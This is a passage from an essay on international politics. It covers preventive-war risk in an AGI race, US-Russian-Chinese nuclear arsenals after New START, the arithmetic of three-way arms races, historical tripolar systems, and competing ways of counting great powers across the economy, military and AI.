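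Rendall and colleagues also give reasons why a preventive war over AI might not happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and so never fear it enough to fight. Cyberattacks might fail to stop a rival's programme. Bombing its data centres would mean attacking a country with nuclear weapons over an activity that looks harmless, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China doing so, though they do not rule it out. The United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and either country might take a similar risk if the other's AI were visibly improving itself.

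Disbelief is the weakest of these protections, since it would disappear as the evidence improved. Nuclear retaliation should last longer. In the RAND collection, James Fearon argues that even superintelligence could not guarantee a successful first strike, because nobody could test one in advance and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep critical systems off computer networks. If he is right, a country that lost the AI race would still be safe from invasion, so it would have much less reason to go to war to avoid losing. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe, so they might still go to war if they wrongly thought their deterrent was about to fail.

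In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. They thought a country was more likely to launch a preventive attack to remain the only one with AGI than to stop a rival from developing it first. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion.

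A country with a temporary monopoly on AGI would fit Copeland's theory better than Organski's, because it would be the strongest power and would expect its lead to shrink. The United States did not attack to preserve its atomic monopoly, which offers some reassurance, but a country with AGI might be more confident of winning than American planners were in the late 1940s.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in the revised RAND study: the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what losses it would bring, and whether they think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The risk of attack is highest if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages that arrive quickly and last. Germany in 1914 was a dangerous case on nearly every variable. Its leaders expected a large shift, had a plan they thought could work and believed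 war with Russia was coming. They also badly underestimated the losses, a mistake that a nuclear-armed country would find harder to make.

The RAND study also suggests dispersing and hardening data centres so that an attack could not stop a country's AI programme. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues for putting such resilience ahead of winning the race. Once built, resilient data centres should weaken the case for a preventive attack. During construction, however, a rival might see a last chance to strike, much as German planners saw their chances of victory shrink with each new Russian railway. Some strategists would instead keep data centres vulnerable to sabotage as a standing deterrent.

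### Which country thinks it is declining

The United States could see itself as the declining power if its leaders looked mainly at China's industrial growth, and China could see itself that way if its leaders thought an American lead in AI would soon outweigh everything else. Under Copeland's theory, the state that fears decline more is the more dangerous one, and both could fear it at the same time.

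American statements are mixed. In 2024 a commission advising Congress recommended a crash programme to reach AGI, modelled on the wartime atomic bomb project, which suggests anxiety about being overtaken. President Trump has insisted that "we are leading China, and all others". His administration has also loosened controls on advanced chip exports to China, allowing conditional sales of Nvidia's H200. A government that feared steep decline would probably keep its best chips, and Rendall and colleagues take the looser controls as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

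Rendall and colleagues also find little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that Americans have built and promoted almost all of the story of a Chinese race. If China does not expect AI to decide the balance of power, it has no reason to start a preventive war over AI. But public behaviour is weak evidence of what leaders fear in private, and Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race could persuade China to join one. They would prefer the United States and China to share research on AI safety, as the United States shared methods for preventing unauthorised nuclear launches with the Soviet Union.

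Taiwan is where fear of decline could do the most damage. China claims the island, the United States helps to arm it, and factories there make a large share of the world's advanced chips. Chinese leaders might decide to act before AI made American forces too strong to challenge. American leaders might decide that losing Taiwan would end their lead in AI, and so be more willing to fight for the island.

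Export controls could make war less likely by slowing China's progress, or more likely by reducing what China would lose if a war stopped Taiwanese production. Copeland's later book *Economic Interdependence and War* argues that a state dependent on foreign goods becomes more dangerous when it expects to lose access to them. A war over Taiwan would not need to begin over AI. In 1914 the quarrel was over Serbia, and German fear of Russia helped turn it into a European war.

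## Three nuclear powers: the United States, Russia and China

Fear of decline is harder to manage when a government has two rivals to watch. The United States and the Soviet Union could each settle for rough nuclear equality because neither had another opponent of similar strength. In 2026 the United States faces Russia, which has about as many nuclear weapons as the United States, and China, which has far fewer but is adding them faster than any other country. No agreement limits the size of any of the three arsenals.

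### The arsenals in 2026

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a count they have since updated, give these estimates of warheads for 2026.

| | Deployed | Stored for military use | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | 620 |

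The military stockpile is the most useful figure, because it leaves out retired warheads awaiting dismantling. China keeps nearly all of its warheads in storage, separate from the missiles that would carry them.

China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019 (Zhang, *China's Nuclear Buildup*, 2026), and the US Defense Department expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. But *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that it grew only from about 600 warheads to about 620 during 2025. To have 1,000 in January 2030, China would have to add about 95 a year. It probably could, since it already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than the United States or Russia. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that its existing plutonium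 and enriched uranium might be enough for about 1,000 warheads.

American forecasts of Chinese nuclear forces have a poor record. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, but in 2020 the Pentagon put the number in the low 200s. In 2022 the Pentagon projected about 1,500 by 2035, but it has left that figure out of its reports since 2023. Even 1,500 would be less than half the current American stockpile.

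Senior American officers have suggested that China wants to match the United States, but Zhang, drawing on Chinese sources, argues that China's leaders have sized their nuclear force since the 1960s according to which country they saw as the main adversary, which is now the United States. Kristensen and colleagues also find no evidence that China's expansion will produce parity. Zhang's reading is only partly reassuring, because a force designed to survive an American attack may have to grow whenever American forces do.

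### Arms control after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. (The table shows higher numbers because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead.) The treaty also allowed up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, but these stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed.

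In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. His government never formally replied, and hours after the treaty expired he called for a "new, improved, and modernized" one, DW (2026) reported. The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that month that Russia would respect the old caps as long as it saw the United States doing so. That promise is hard to check. Even while the treaty was in force, American officials thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit during parts of 2024.

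Trump wants China in the next agreement. On 19 November 2026 he met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of their declaration, which repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but contains no limits or timetable. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts first. But Trump said that when he asked the Chinese to stop building, they asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, so China may still hold to that condition in private.

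The three countries had not begun negotiations by December, according to Daryl Kimball's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026). Kimball proposes that they join Britain and France in freezing the size of their nuclear forces. A freeze would be easier for Washington and Moscow to accept than for Beijing, because it would keep China's stockpile at about a sixth the size of the American one. Kimball also told The Moscow Times (2026) that letting the old limits lapse to bring China in could backfire, since China is building up its forces to counter the American threat.

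### Why three countries cannot all match their rivals

Let U, R and C be the American, Russian and Chinese stockpiles. If each country wants at least as many warheads as its two rivals combined, the demands are:

- U ≥ R + C
- R ≥ U + C
- C ≥ U + R

Suppose the United States, Russia and China each want at least as many nuclear weapons as the other two combined. If U, R and C are the sizes of their arsenals, this requires U ≥ R + C, R ≥ U + C and C ≥ U + R. Adding these inequalities gives U + R + C ≥ 2(U + R + C), which is impossible unless all three have no weapons. With only two countries, the conditions would be U ≥ R and R ≥ U, which equal arsenals satisfy.

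China is not asking for this much, but a weaker set of demands causes the same problem. Suppose only the United States wants to match both rivals combined, and Russia wants to equal the United States. Then U ≥ R + C and R ≥ U, which can both be true only if C is zero. Starting from today's stockpiles, the United States would build up to 5,020 warheads. Russia would follow to 5,020, the United States would go to 5,640, and the race would continue in steps of 620 even if China never built another warhead.

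Russia and the United States also count different opponents. Averre (2026), in *Trump’s Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*, quotes Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired Russian general who handled arms treaties. Buzhinsky says that Russia deters the United States, Britain and France, while the United States deters Russia and China, and China deters India and the United States. Britain has about 225 warheads and France about 290, so Russia counts its own 4,400 against a combined 4,215 for the three Western countries. If the United States counts Russia and China together, it has 3,700 against their 5,020. Moscow can therefore see rough equality while Washington sees itself well behind.

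### How many warheads are enough

A country that wants only a second-strike capability does not need to match its rivals' arsenals. How many warheads it needs depends heavily on where it keeps them. Suppose a country has 600 warheads, and one rival's attack destroys 90% of those in silos, whose locations are known, but only 10% of those hidden on submarines and mobile launchers. A second rival then attacks the remaining warheads and destroys the same percentages.

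| Where the 600 warheads are | Left after one attack | Left after both |
|---|---|---|
| All in silos | 60 | 6 |
| Half in silos, half hidden | 300 | 246 |
| All hidden | 540 | 486 |

A country with 3,000 warheads, all in silos, would have only 30 left after both attacks. The country with 600, half of them hidden, would still have 246, enough to destroy the largest cities of both attackers.

A country with two rivals needs more warheads that can survive an attack, because retaliating against one rival leaves fewer to deter the other. If it thinks 100 surviving warheads will deter each rival, it needs 200. But all three countries can meet that requirement at once, whereas they cannot each have more weapons than the other two combined.

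The strongest reply is that many military planners want to be able to destroy an enemy's weapons before launch, not just retaliate, so that they can limit the damage if deterrence fails. That requires a force that grows with the enemy's. If planners aim two warheads at every silo, the United States needs two hundred more warheads when China builds a hundred more silos. But the closer the United States came to this goal, the less China and Russia could rely on being able to retaliate, and the more weapons both would build. The example also assumes that hidden weapons stay hidden, which AI might change.

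Missiles in silos are especially dangerous when each carries several warheads. Kristensen and Korda note that one such missile could destroy the weapons in up to ten silos, so leaders in a crisis may feel pressure to fire first. China apparently has not put multiple-warhead missiles in its three new silo fields.

### Defences, bystanders and unknown attackers

Missile defences built against one rival can alarm both. American interceptors that could stop 200 Chinese warheads would cut the 246 surviving warheads in the example to 46. They would also work against Russian missiles, and according to Kristensen (2026), Russian leaders have long believed that American defences could one day threaten their ability to retaliate. Russia and China have jointly condemned Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned defence system. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation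 risks* (2026) puts the system's estimated cost at $1.2 trillion. In 1972 the United States could limit its defences in a bargain with one rival, but now a limit that satisfied Russia would also leave the United States less protected against China.

Any two of the three can also combine against the third. In its 2026 defence strategy, the Pentagon warns of a "simultaneity problem", in which adversaries act together in several regions. Russia and China are not full nuclear allies, and Baev (2026) finds strict limits to their cooperation on deterrence. Yet Hans Kristensen told Breaking Defense (2025) that part of Russia likes China's build-up because it helps Russia stand up to the United States. Even without an alliance, Russia or China could cause the problem by taking advantage of an American war with the other.

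A country that stays out of a nuclear war between its rivals would gain strength relative to them. For that reason, it might do less to stop the war, and the countries fighting might keep weapons in reserve against it or even attack it. Under the American war plan completed in 1960, the United States would have struck China along with the Soviet Union even if China had taken no part in the war, though the planners treated the two countries as a single bloc.

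Identifying an attacker is also harder with three nuclear powers. If a warning satellite failed or a missile came from a submarine, an American president might not know whether Russia or China was responsible. One of the three could try to start a war between the other two, which Cold War strategists called catalytic war. American land-based missiles fired at China would probably fly over Russia, leaving Russian officers only minutes to work out where they were going.

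### The three-way duel

A puzzle from game theory shows why the strongest of three can be in the most danger. Three people shoot at each other until one is left, and chance decides who fires on each turn. The best shooter hits 80% of the time, the second-best 70% and the worst 50%. Each does best to fire at the more accurate of the other two, so the best shooter aims at the second-best, and both of the others aim at the best.

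The best shot is hit first with probability (0.7 + 0.5)/(0.8 + 0.7 + 0.5), or 60%. If the best shot survives to face the worst, the chance of winning that duel is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%. Overall, the best shot wins only 25% of the time (0.4 × 0.62), the second-best 35% and the worst 40%.

A large enough lead reverses this result. If the three hit 100%, 30% and 20% of the time, the best shot wins 56% of the fights. This fits Wohlforth's view that a very large lead is safer than a small one. The puzzle also assumes that a person who is hit cannot fire back. A state with a secure second strike can, which removes most of the reason to shoot at it. The puzzle is a better guide to contests in which an attack can leave the victim unable to fight back, such as conventional wars of conquest.

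### Three-power systems in history

The political scientist R. Harrison Wagner argued in 1986 that a world of three roughly equal powers should be peaceful. If one conquered another, the conqueror would be twice as strong as the third, so the third has to help the victim. An aggressor who expects this will not attack. The argument works only if the third power sees the danger and acts in time.

Randall Schweller counts a state as a pole if it has more than half the strength of the strongest, which gives three poles in the late 1930s: the United States, the Soviet Union and Germany. Hitler planned to seize Europe's resources and defeat the Soviet Union before turning to the United States. In August 1939 Stalin signed a pact with Germany instead of opposing it, and the two divided Poland. The United States stayed out while Germany conquered France, and in June 1941 Germany invaded the Soviet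 Union. Schweller puts much of the blame for the war on the powers' aims. He argues that Germany and the Soviet Union wanted to change the existing order, and that the United States was content with it but did little to defend it.

Dylan Motin, who published a study of three-power systems in 2024, does not accept this case as one of them, because he thinks France was still a leading military power in 1940. He had to go back to antiquity and early medieval China to find clearer cases. He counted "central wars", meaning intense wars that involved most of the great powers and could have destroyed at least one of them.

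| System | Great powers | Central wars |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Mediterranean, 281–202 BC | Egypt, the Seleucid Empire, Macedon | 4 |
| China, AD 214–264 | Wei, Wu, Shu | 3 |
| China, AD 535–577 | Eastern Wei (later Northern Qi), Western Wei (later Northern Zhou), Liang (later Chen) | 2 |

That makes nine central wars in 174 years, or one every 19 years. In earlier work, Motin found one every 39 years in multipolar systems and one every 35 in bipolar ones. The two weaker powers usually sided against the strongest, though in the last case they never formed an open alliance. When one power began to collapse, the others rushed to seize its territory. The second-strongest power started seven of the nine wars and the weakest started none. Motin argues that the second-strongest power starts wars because it can hope to take first place and expects the weakest not to help the leader become even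 stronger.

The difference in war rates is suggestive but weak evidence. If central wars happened at random, once every 39 years on average, there would be about a 4% chance of nine or more in 174 years. Motin allows that the fighting among Wei, Wu and Shu could count as one long war. That would reduce the total to seven, and the chance of at least seven is about 16%. The Chinese states also each hoped to rule a reunited China, which gave them a reason to fight regardless of how many there were. It would be fairer to compare these cases with two-power and many-power systems from the same regions and periods.

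Motin thinks the pressures of a three-power system are the same in any age, and he expects Russia and China to keep working together against the United States. But none of the powers he studied could retaliate after being conquered, so his evidence supports the prediction about who sides with whom better than it supports a forecast of war among countries with nuclear weapons.

### Three or more AI powers

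Coalitions would matter among AI powers too, and might form faster than nuclear ones. Two countries with nuclear weapons can combine their arsenals only if they are willing to fight together. Two AI powers could pool chips and electricity, and one could give the other a copy of its best model. As with nuclear arsenals, if the leading country wanted as much compute as its two nearest rivals combined, and one of those rivals wanted to equal the leader, they could not both succeed.

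Suspicion of third parties would probably be worse. A government whose data centre failed would have to decide whether the cause was an accident or sabotage and, if sabotage, who did it. An attacker could use another country's open-weight model to mislead investigators. If two AI powers kept damaging each other's training runs, a third could catch up. Such a contest would resemble the three-way duel more closely than nuclear deterrence does, because a country that lost its main data centres might be unable to retaliate in kind.

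Limits on AI would be harder to write, because there is no obvious equivalent to New START's cap of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Inspectors could count chips, but a better training method could make the same chips produce a much stronger model. Even warheads are difficult to count from outside. Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 Chinese warheads only by assigning up to 160 of them to the new silos.

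It is also unclear what an AI second strike would be. In the warhead example, 246 surviving warheads are a terrible threat whether the attacker has 4,000 or 8,000. The value of an AI model in a conflict, by contrast, may depend on whether it is better than the opponent's. A country could easily hide copies of its model, but it would need surviving data centres to run them at scale, and a weaker model might achieve little against a stronger one. The United States, Russia and China could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. An AI power without nuclear weapons, such as Japan or a Gulf state, would have to rely on an ally to do so.

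Nuclear arsenals also change slowly enough for rivals to respond, whereas AI developers can overtake one another within months. If weaker powers tend to side against the strongest, such rapid changes could leave governments unsure which power to oppose. Alignments among three powers can shift quickly even without new technology. In third-century China, Wu declared allegiance to Wei in 217 so that it could attack Shu, then renounced that allegiance in 222 after defeating Shu. Wei then attacked Wu, and within a few years Wu and Shu were fighting Wei together.

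## Counting the great powers: economies, nuclear arms and AI give different numbers

The United States, Russia and China are the leading nuclear powers. Russia's economy is barely large enough for a great power by past standards, while Japan and Germany have large enough economies but small armed forces. In frontier AI, the usual count is two powers. The number of poles in 2026 therefore depends on what is measured and how much of it a country needs to count as a pole.

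### Measures of national strength

Political scientists have long relied on the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) from the Correlates of War project. It averages a state's shares of the world total in six categories: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. A country with 18% of the world's people gets three percentage points from population alone.

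CINC suits the age of steel and conscript armies better than the present, because it leaves out technology, education and the quality of government. It gives several results that few specialists would accept. It shows the Soviet Union overtaking the United States in the 1970s, when, as Lind points out, the Soviet Union was failing to keep up with new technology. It also shows China near parity with the United States in the 1980s, and ranks India third in the world in 2007, far ahead of France, Germany and Britain.

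Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, is simpler, and economists have estimated it for past centuries. But it includes what people need just to survive. A hundred million farmers who eat most of what they grow add to GDP, but a government cannot take much of their harvest to pay for an army or a laboratory. GDP also measures what a country could do, which may differ from what it can do now. In 1939 the United States had the nineteenth-largest military in the world, and five years later it had by far the most powerful. The Stimson Center doubts that a modern service economy could change as quickly, since a call centre is harder to turn into a weapons plant than a car factory is.

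Michael Beckley, an American political scientist, measures a country's power by multiplying its GDP by its GDP per person, which equals GDP²/population. He reasons that a large population produces a lot but also costs a lot to support and govern. If two countries have the same GDP but one has four times as many people, the more populous country scores a quarter as much and would need twice the GDP to match the other's score. China has about four times the American population, so it scores far below the United States on this measure even if its GDP is somewhat larger.

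The formula can lower a country's score even when its GDP grows. Suppose a country of 100 people produces 100 units, for a score of 100, and then gains a province where 40 people produce 10 units. Its GDP rises to 110, but its score falls to 110²/140, or about 86. A poor province can be a burden, but averaging it in also hides how advanced the rest of the country is. Lind points out that about 50 million people live in places such as Beijing and Shanghai, where incomes are much higher than the Chinese average. China can build stealth aircraft and train AI models there, even if its interior is poor.

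### Lind's thresholds

Counting the poles requires both a measure of strength and a rule for how strong a pole has to be. Lind derived such a rule from history. She took a list of great powers from 1820 to 1990 on which scholars largely agree, and calculated each one's strength in each decade as a percentage of the leading state's (Britain in the nineteenth century, the United States in the twentieth). This gave her 76 observations of economic strength and 92 of military strength. She calls the middle half of the observations the "normal range" and treats the bottom of that range as the threshold for a great power.

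She also tested how well each measure separated the great powers on the list from all other countries. GDP and Beckley's measure did well. GDP per person did not, because many small countries are rich, while pre-war Japan and the Soviet Union built advanced weapons despite being fairly poor.

The table gives her results for 2023 as percentages of the American figure. GDP is adjusted for purchasing power, to allow for lower prices in poorer countries.

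| | GDP | GDP × GDP per person | Military spending | Military personnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past great powers, normal range | 17–45% | 8–28% | 23–105% | 88–267% |
| Past great powers, median | 27% | 15% | 48% | 175% |
| China | 130% | 36% | 32% | 153% |
| Russia | near the threshold | low end of the range | far below | below |
| India | above the threshold | 6% | 8–10% | above the threshold |
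| Japan | above the median | above the median | 5% | 18% |
| Germany | above the median | above the median | 7% | 14% |

Only the United States and China are above every threshold, so Lind concludes that the world has two poles. She considers it irrelevant whether China will catch up with the United States, because the typical great power had only about a quarter of the leader's GDP and was still dangerous. At its peak, the Soviet Union reached 16% on Beckley's measure, less than half of China's score.

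The Soviet Union was ahead of today's China only in military spending, where it matched the United States. It spent 12–14% of its GDP on its military, while China spends about 2%. If China could spend 5% without hurting its economy, its military spending would rise from 32% of the American level to about 80%.

Some actual great powers fell short of Lind's thresholds. Each threshold is at the bottom of the middle half of her observations of great powers, so a quarter of those observations fall below it. Because a state has to pass all four tests, the combined standard would exclude at least about a quarter of the historical cases and probably more. This does little for the case that Japan or Germany is a great power, since their military spending is well within the 2–13% that was normal for middle powers. It matters more for Russia, which fails the military spending test most clearly. Lind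 notes that figures in dollars understate China's military spending, because China pays its soldiers Chinese wages in its own currency, and the same is true of Russia.

The list also poses a problem for Lind's conclusion. For the Cold War it names six great powers: the United States, the Soviet Union, China, France, Germany and Britain. Lind still calls that period bipolar because the top two were so far ahead of the others. She acknowledges that scholars agree less about the list after 1950. Without the four weaker states, her thresholds would probably be higher, and China would be most likely to fall short on military spending.

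India could be the next country to qualify. China's score on Beckley's measure rose from 2% in 1990 to over 8% in 2002. India's score is already 6%, but India would also have to more than double its military spending relative to America's. Even then, Tellis (2025), in *Multipolar Dreams, Bipolar Realities*, expects India's rise to bring it more prominence but not necessarily matching influence.

### One pole, two or several

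Brooks and Wohlforth (2023), in *The Myth of Multipolarity*, argued that the world still had one pole. They conceded that the United States no longer leads on every measure, but thought its lead was clear on the right ones. For more than two decades, they have judged polarity by the gap between the United States and the next state in military, economic and technological strength. That gap has narrowed since the 1990s, so they call the present system "partial unipolarity".

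Shifrinson (2023), in *The Long Unipolar Moment?*, replied that great powers have never been equals. Austria-Hungary and Russia were technologically backward in 1914, yet everyone counts them as poles. In his view, a pole needs good enough technology and enough strength to affect other leading states' decisions and fight them credibly. He also argued that the United States doesn't act like a country without rivals. Officials and experts routinely say that it can't meet its commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at the same time, and it has worked hard to enlist India and Japan against China.

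Brooks and Wohlforth answered that Shifrinson's standard was so low that Ukraine, Iran and North Korea would meet it, which would make every system multipolar. This is a fair objection to a definition based on influence. It is weaker against Lind, who also rejects parity with the leader as the test but sets a threshold that few countries pass.

In their Stimson Center review, Emma Ashford and Evan Cooper see "unbalanced multipolarity", in which the United States and China lead but second-rank powers such as Japan, India, Germany and Turkey also matter. They compared several indices and were wary of Beckley's because its results differ from almost all the others and suit American policymakers well. They also quote Mark Leonard's calculation that the American and communist camps together produced 88% of the world's GDP in 1950, while the same countries now produce 57%.

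That fall is large, but it concerns camps, so it is better evidence of changes in polarisation than in the number of poles. Lind (2025), in *The Multipolar Mirage*, accepts that middle powers have grown, but argues that none of them is strong enough on its own to be a great power. Their share of world GDP doubled from about 15% in 1990 to 30% in 2022, and their share of military spending rose from 7% to 15%. A single country with 30% of the world economy would be a great power, but this share is divided among many countries.

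The European Union is the hardest case for this reply. Anne-Marie Slaughter, who criticised Brooks and Wohlforth alongside Shifrinson, put its GDP in 2023 at $17.8 trillion, close to China's $19.4 trillion, and its military spending in the same range as China's. Brooks and Wohlforth answered that a pole must be able to use its resources at any time and in every field, and that the EU cannot because its members control their own armies and often disagree. Slaughter's figures use market exchange rates, by which China's GDP was 72% of America's $26.9 trillion, while Lind's table has it at 130%. Both percentages are well above Lind's threshold, but China's economy is the largest in the world only by the higher one.

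| What is compared | What makes a state a pole | Number of poles |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between the first state and the second | Rough equality with the leader | One |
| Each state's strength as a share of the leader's | As large a share as past great powers had | Two |
| How much strength lies outside the top two | Being a capable second-rank power | Several, of unequal size |
| A state's effect on other leading states | Influence in peace and a credible fight in war | At least two |

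Brooks and Wohlforth also thought that taking a fifth of Ukraine would not transform Russia's international position, and that gaining Taiwan would not transform China's. The claim about Taiwan depends heavily on how national strength is measured. Taiwan's GDP is small compared with China's. If control of chips becomes an important part of national strength, Taiwan's chip factories make it worth much more than its GDP suggests, although a war might well destroy them.

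### What AI adds to the count

One option is not to count AI separately. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) argues that scholars should treat AI as a change in the sources of power, rather than as one more capability. If so, strength in AI should eventually appear in a country's GDP and armed forces. But this takes time, and a government worried about what a rival's AI will do in three years can't wait for the economic statistics.

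Analysts who do count AI separately have at least five measures, which can put countries in different orders.

- **Total compute** is not always easy to assign to a country. If an American company owns a data centre in a Gulf state, the chips are in one country and the company answers to another. The host could seize the building, and the United States could stop the supply of new chips.
- **The best model** shows who leads in research. It does not show how much work a country can get done. Suppose one country's model needs one unit of compute for a task and its rival's weaker model needs three. If the rival has five times as much compute, it can do two-thirds more of that task, provided that its model can do the task at all.
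- **Access to other countries' models** can give a country without a leading developer much of the benefit. With an open-weight model it need not fear losing access, but it needs its own chips to run the model and must wait for somebody else to release a better one.
- **Chip production** favours Taiwan and South Korea, which make advanced chips, and the Netherlands, where one company makes the machines needed to print the most advanced ones. None of the three is a great power by Lind's standard. They can hold up other countries' plans, but cannot do much else with this advantage.
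- **Adoption** is the use of AI by businesses, armed forces and government offices. A small rich country may have the highest rate of use, while a large one has far more use in total. A country with slightly worse models could also gain more from AI if its factories adopted it faster.

These measures also change at different speeds. A chip factory takes years to build, and data centres are slow to build too, but the best model may remain the best for only a few months. Once a data centre is built, it can do commercial work one week and analyse satellite images for an army the next, so a country can turn civilian compute to military use much faster than it could turn car factories into bomber plants.

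The same lead in months can be large or small, depending on how fast the technology is improving. If an ability doubles every *D* months, a country *L* months behind has 2^(−*L*/*D*) of the leader's ability. A country six months behind has 84% if the ability doubles every two years, 50% if it doubles every six months and 25% if it doubles every three months. The formula works better for compute than for intelligence, because intelligence has no agreed unit.

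The number of AI powers also depends on how easily others can copy a breakthrough. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a dispute over whether rivals will imitate each advance quickly or find catching up increasingly slow and expensive. Quick imitation might keep several countries near the frontier, while slower imitation could make the leader the only pole in AI. In *The AI Divide* (2026), Winter-Levy and Leicht warn that competition between the United States and China could leave most other countries behind, which would mean two poles.

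Lind's method cannot determine how much AI a great power needs. It infers the threshold from states that scholars already accept as great powers, and nobody has a list of such states for an age in which AI decided wars or economic growth. Her finding that states with a quarter of the leader's GDP could still compete may not apply to AI. An army a quarter of the size of its opponent's can defend a river or a mountain range, but a model that finds a quarter of the weaknesses in a computer network may be of little use if the defender's model has already found and repaired them all.

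### Different fields, different numbers of poles

Polarity is mismatched when fields such as nuclear weapons, the economy and AI have different numbers of leading states. The table uses Lind's threshold for each field where she gives one. The economic count is a minimum because other countries may also pass her threshold.

| Field | Standard | Leading states |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | At least 8% of the leader's GDP × GDP per person | At least five: the United States, China, Japan, Germany and, narrowly, Russia |
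| Military spending | At least 23% of the leader's | Two: the United States and China |
| Nuclear weapons | An arsenal close to the largest | Two: Russia and the United States |
| Nuclear weapons | Ability to retaliate after an attack | Three or more, including China |
| Frontier AI | Models at or near the frontier | Two: the United States and China |

Britain led at sea in the nineteenth century, and the United States was once the only state with atomic weapons, but in both periods other states had stronger armies. AI could widen this kind of mismatch between forms of power, because a state can fall far behind in AI and still have a nuclear arsenal that could destroy any opponent.

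Russia in 2026 is in that position. Vladimir Putin once said that whoever leads in AI would "become the ruler of the world", but Lind finds that Russia lags in the frontier technologies most likely to drive growth and military power. She adds that Russia depends on natural resource exports and suffers from corruption and a shortage of skilled people.

Lind also argues that a great power would have defeated Ukraine after invading it in 2022. Russia's failure to do so is weak evidence by itself, because the United States failed to win in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan while both were superpowers. Ukraine also had Western weapons and money. Still, Russia's army could not take Kyiv, whereas the Soviet army had threatened to dominate Europe as far as the Atlantic.

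IP Quarterly's *The Wider View* gives Russia more weight, because it can still change the European order by force. The two judgements are compatible, since Russia could seize territory from a neighbour without being able to conquer Europe. Lind regards nuclear weapons as useful but not enough to make a state a great power. Russia's nuclear weapons did not win it the war, but they discouraged the United States and its allies from sending their own troops to stop Russia.

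Russia could partly make up for its weakness in AI by running open-weight models from China or the United States and training smaller systems for drones and electronic warfare, where it has recent battlefield experience. It would still need chips, which Western export controls make harder to buy. Using Chinese chips and models would make Russia more dependent on China. If China could withhold the next model without much harm to itself, it would have influence over Russian policy that can't be measured by counting warheads.

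### Which count governs behaviour

Waltz thought that a state could not be a great power if the strongest states vastly outmatched it in any one element of strength. Brooks and Wohlforth likewise require a pole to be able to act in every field. On this view, the overall count is what matters, and a state that is strong only in nuclear weapons or only in chips is a lesser power. If AI became an essential element of strength, Russia would not count as a great power, however many warheads it had.

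Joseph Nye, another American political scientist, thought that no single count was enough. In the early 2000s he compared world politics to a chess game on three boards. The top board was military power, where the United States had no equal. The middle board was economic power, where it shared the lead with Europe, Japan and others. The bottom board held everything that crosses borders outside governments' control, from bank transfers to epidemics, and it made no sense to speak of poles there. Nye warned that a player who watches only one board will lose, because moves on one affect the others.

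AI would be on all three of Nye's boards. Armies use it on the top one, countries compete over chips and models on the middle one, and open-weight models circulate on the bottom one. The top board also needs to be divided into conventional and nuclear forces. When Nye wrote, the United States was far ahead in conventional forces, but Russia was its equal in nuclear weapons.

In 1999 Samuel Huntington described a "uni-multipolar" system, with one superpower and several major powers that dominated their own regions. The superpower could block what the others wanted, but needed some of them to settle any important issue. Huntington expected the second-ranking states in each region to seek the superpower's help against the strongest one nearby, and Ukraine and Russia were one of his examples. That prediction has held up well, but the rest of the scheme fits less well now that China competes with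 the United States far beyond its own region.

Robert Keohane, who wrote in the same debate as Shifrinson, thought that the relationship between two countries mattered more than a list of their resources. When countries depend on each other, the one that could more easily do without the other has the advantage. A country may have this advantage in one field and lack it in another, and the two countries may not find out which fields are which until a crisis. The United States can more easily deter a Chinese attack on Japan than an attempt to take Taiwan, though the overall balance of strength is the same in both.

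The war in Ukraine gives some support to all of these views. Overall strength helps explain why Russia could not win quickly, and the nuclear balance helps explain why American troops stayed out. Neither count alone would have predicted both outcomes. The count that matters in a dispute seems to be the number of states with the means to decide it. Those means are nuclear weapons for an invasion of a nuclear-armed country and, for a ban on chip exports, the few factories and machine-makers that could break it.

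The weakness of this approach is that it can explain any outcome if analysts choose the relevant field after the event. It also gives governments little help in advance, because an opponent may move the dispute into another field. For example, a government that is losing a contest over AI may respond with a nuclear alert while the other side still thinks the dispute is about technology.

### Restraint and risky substitutes

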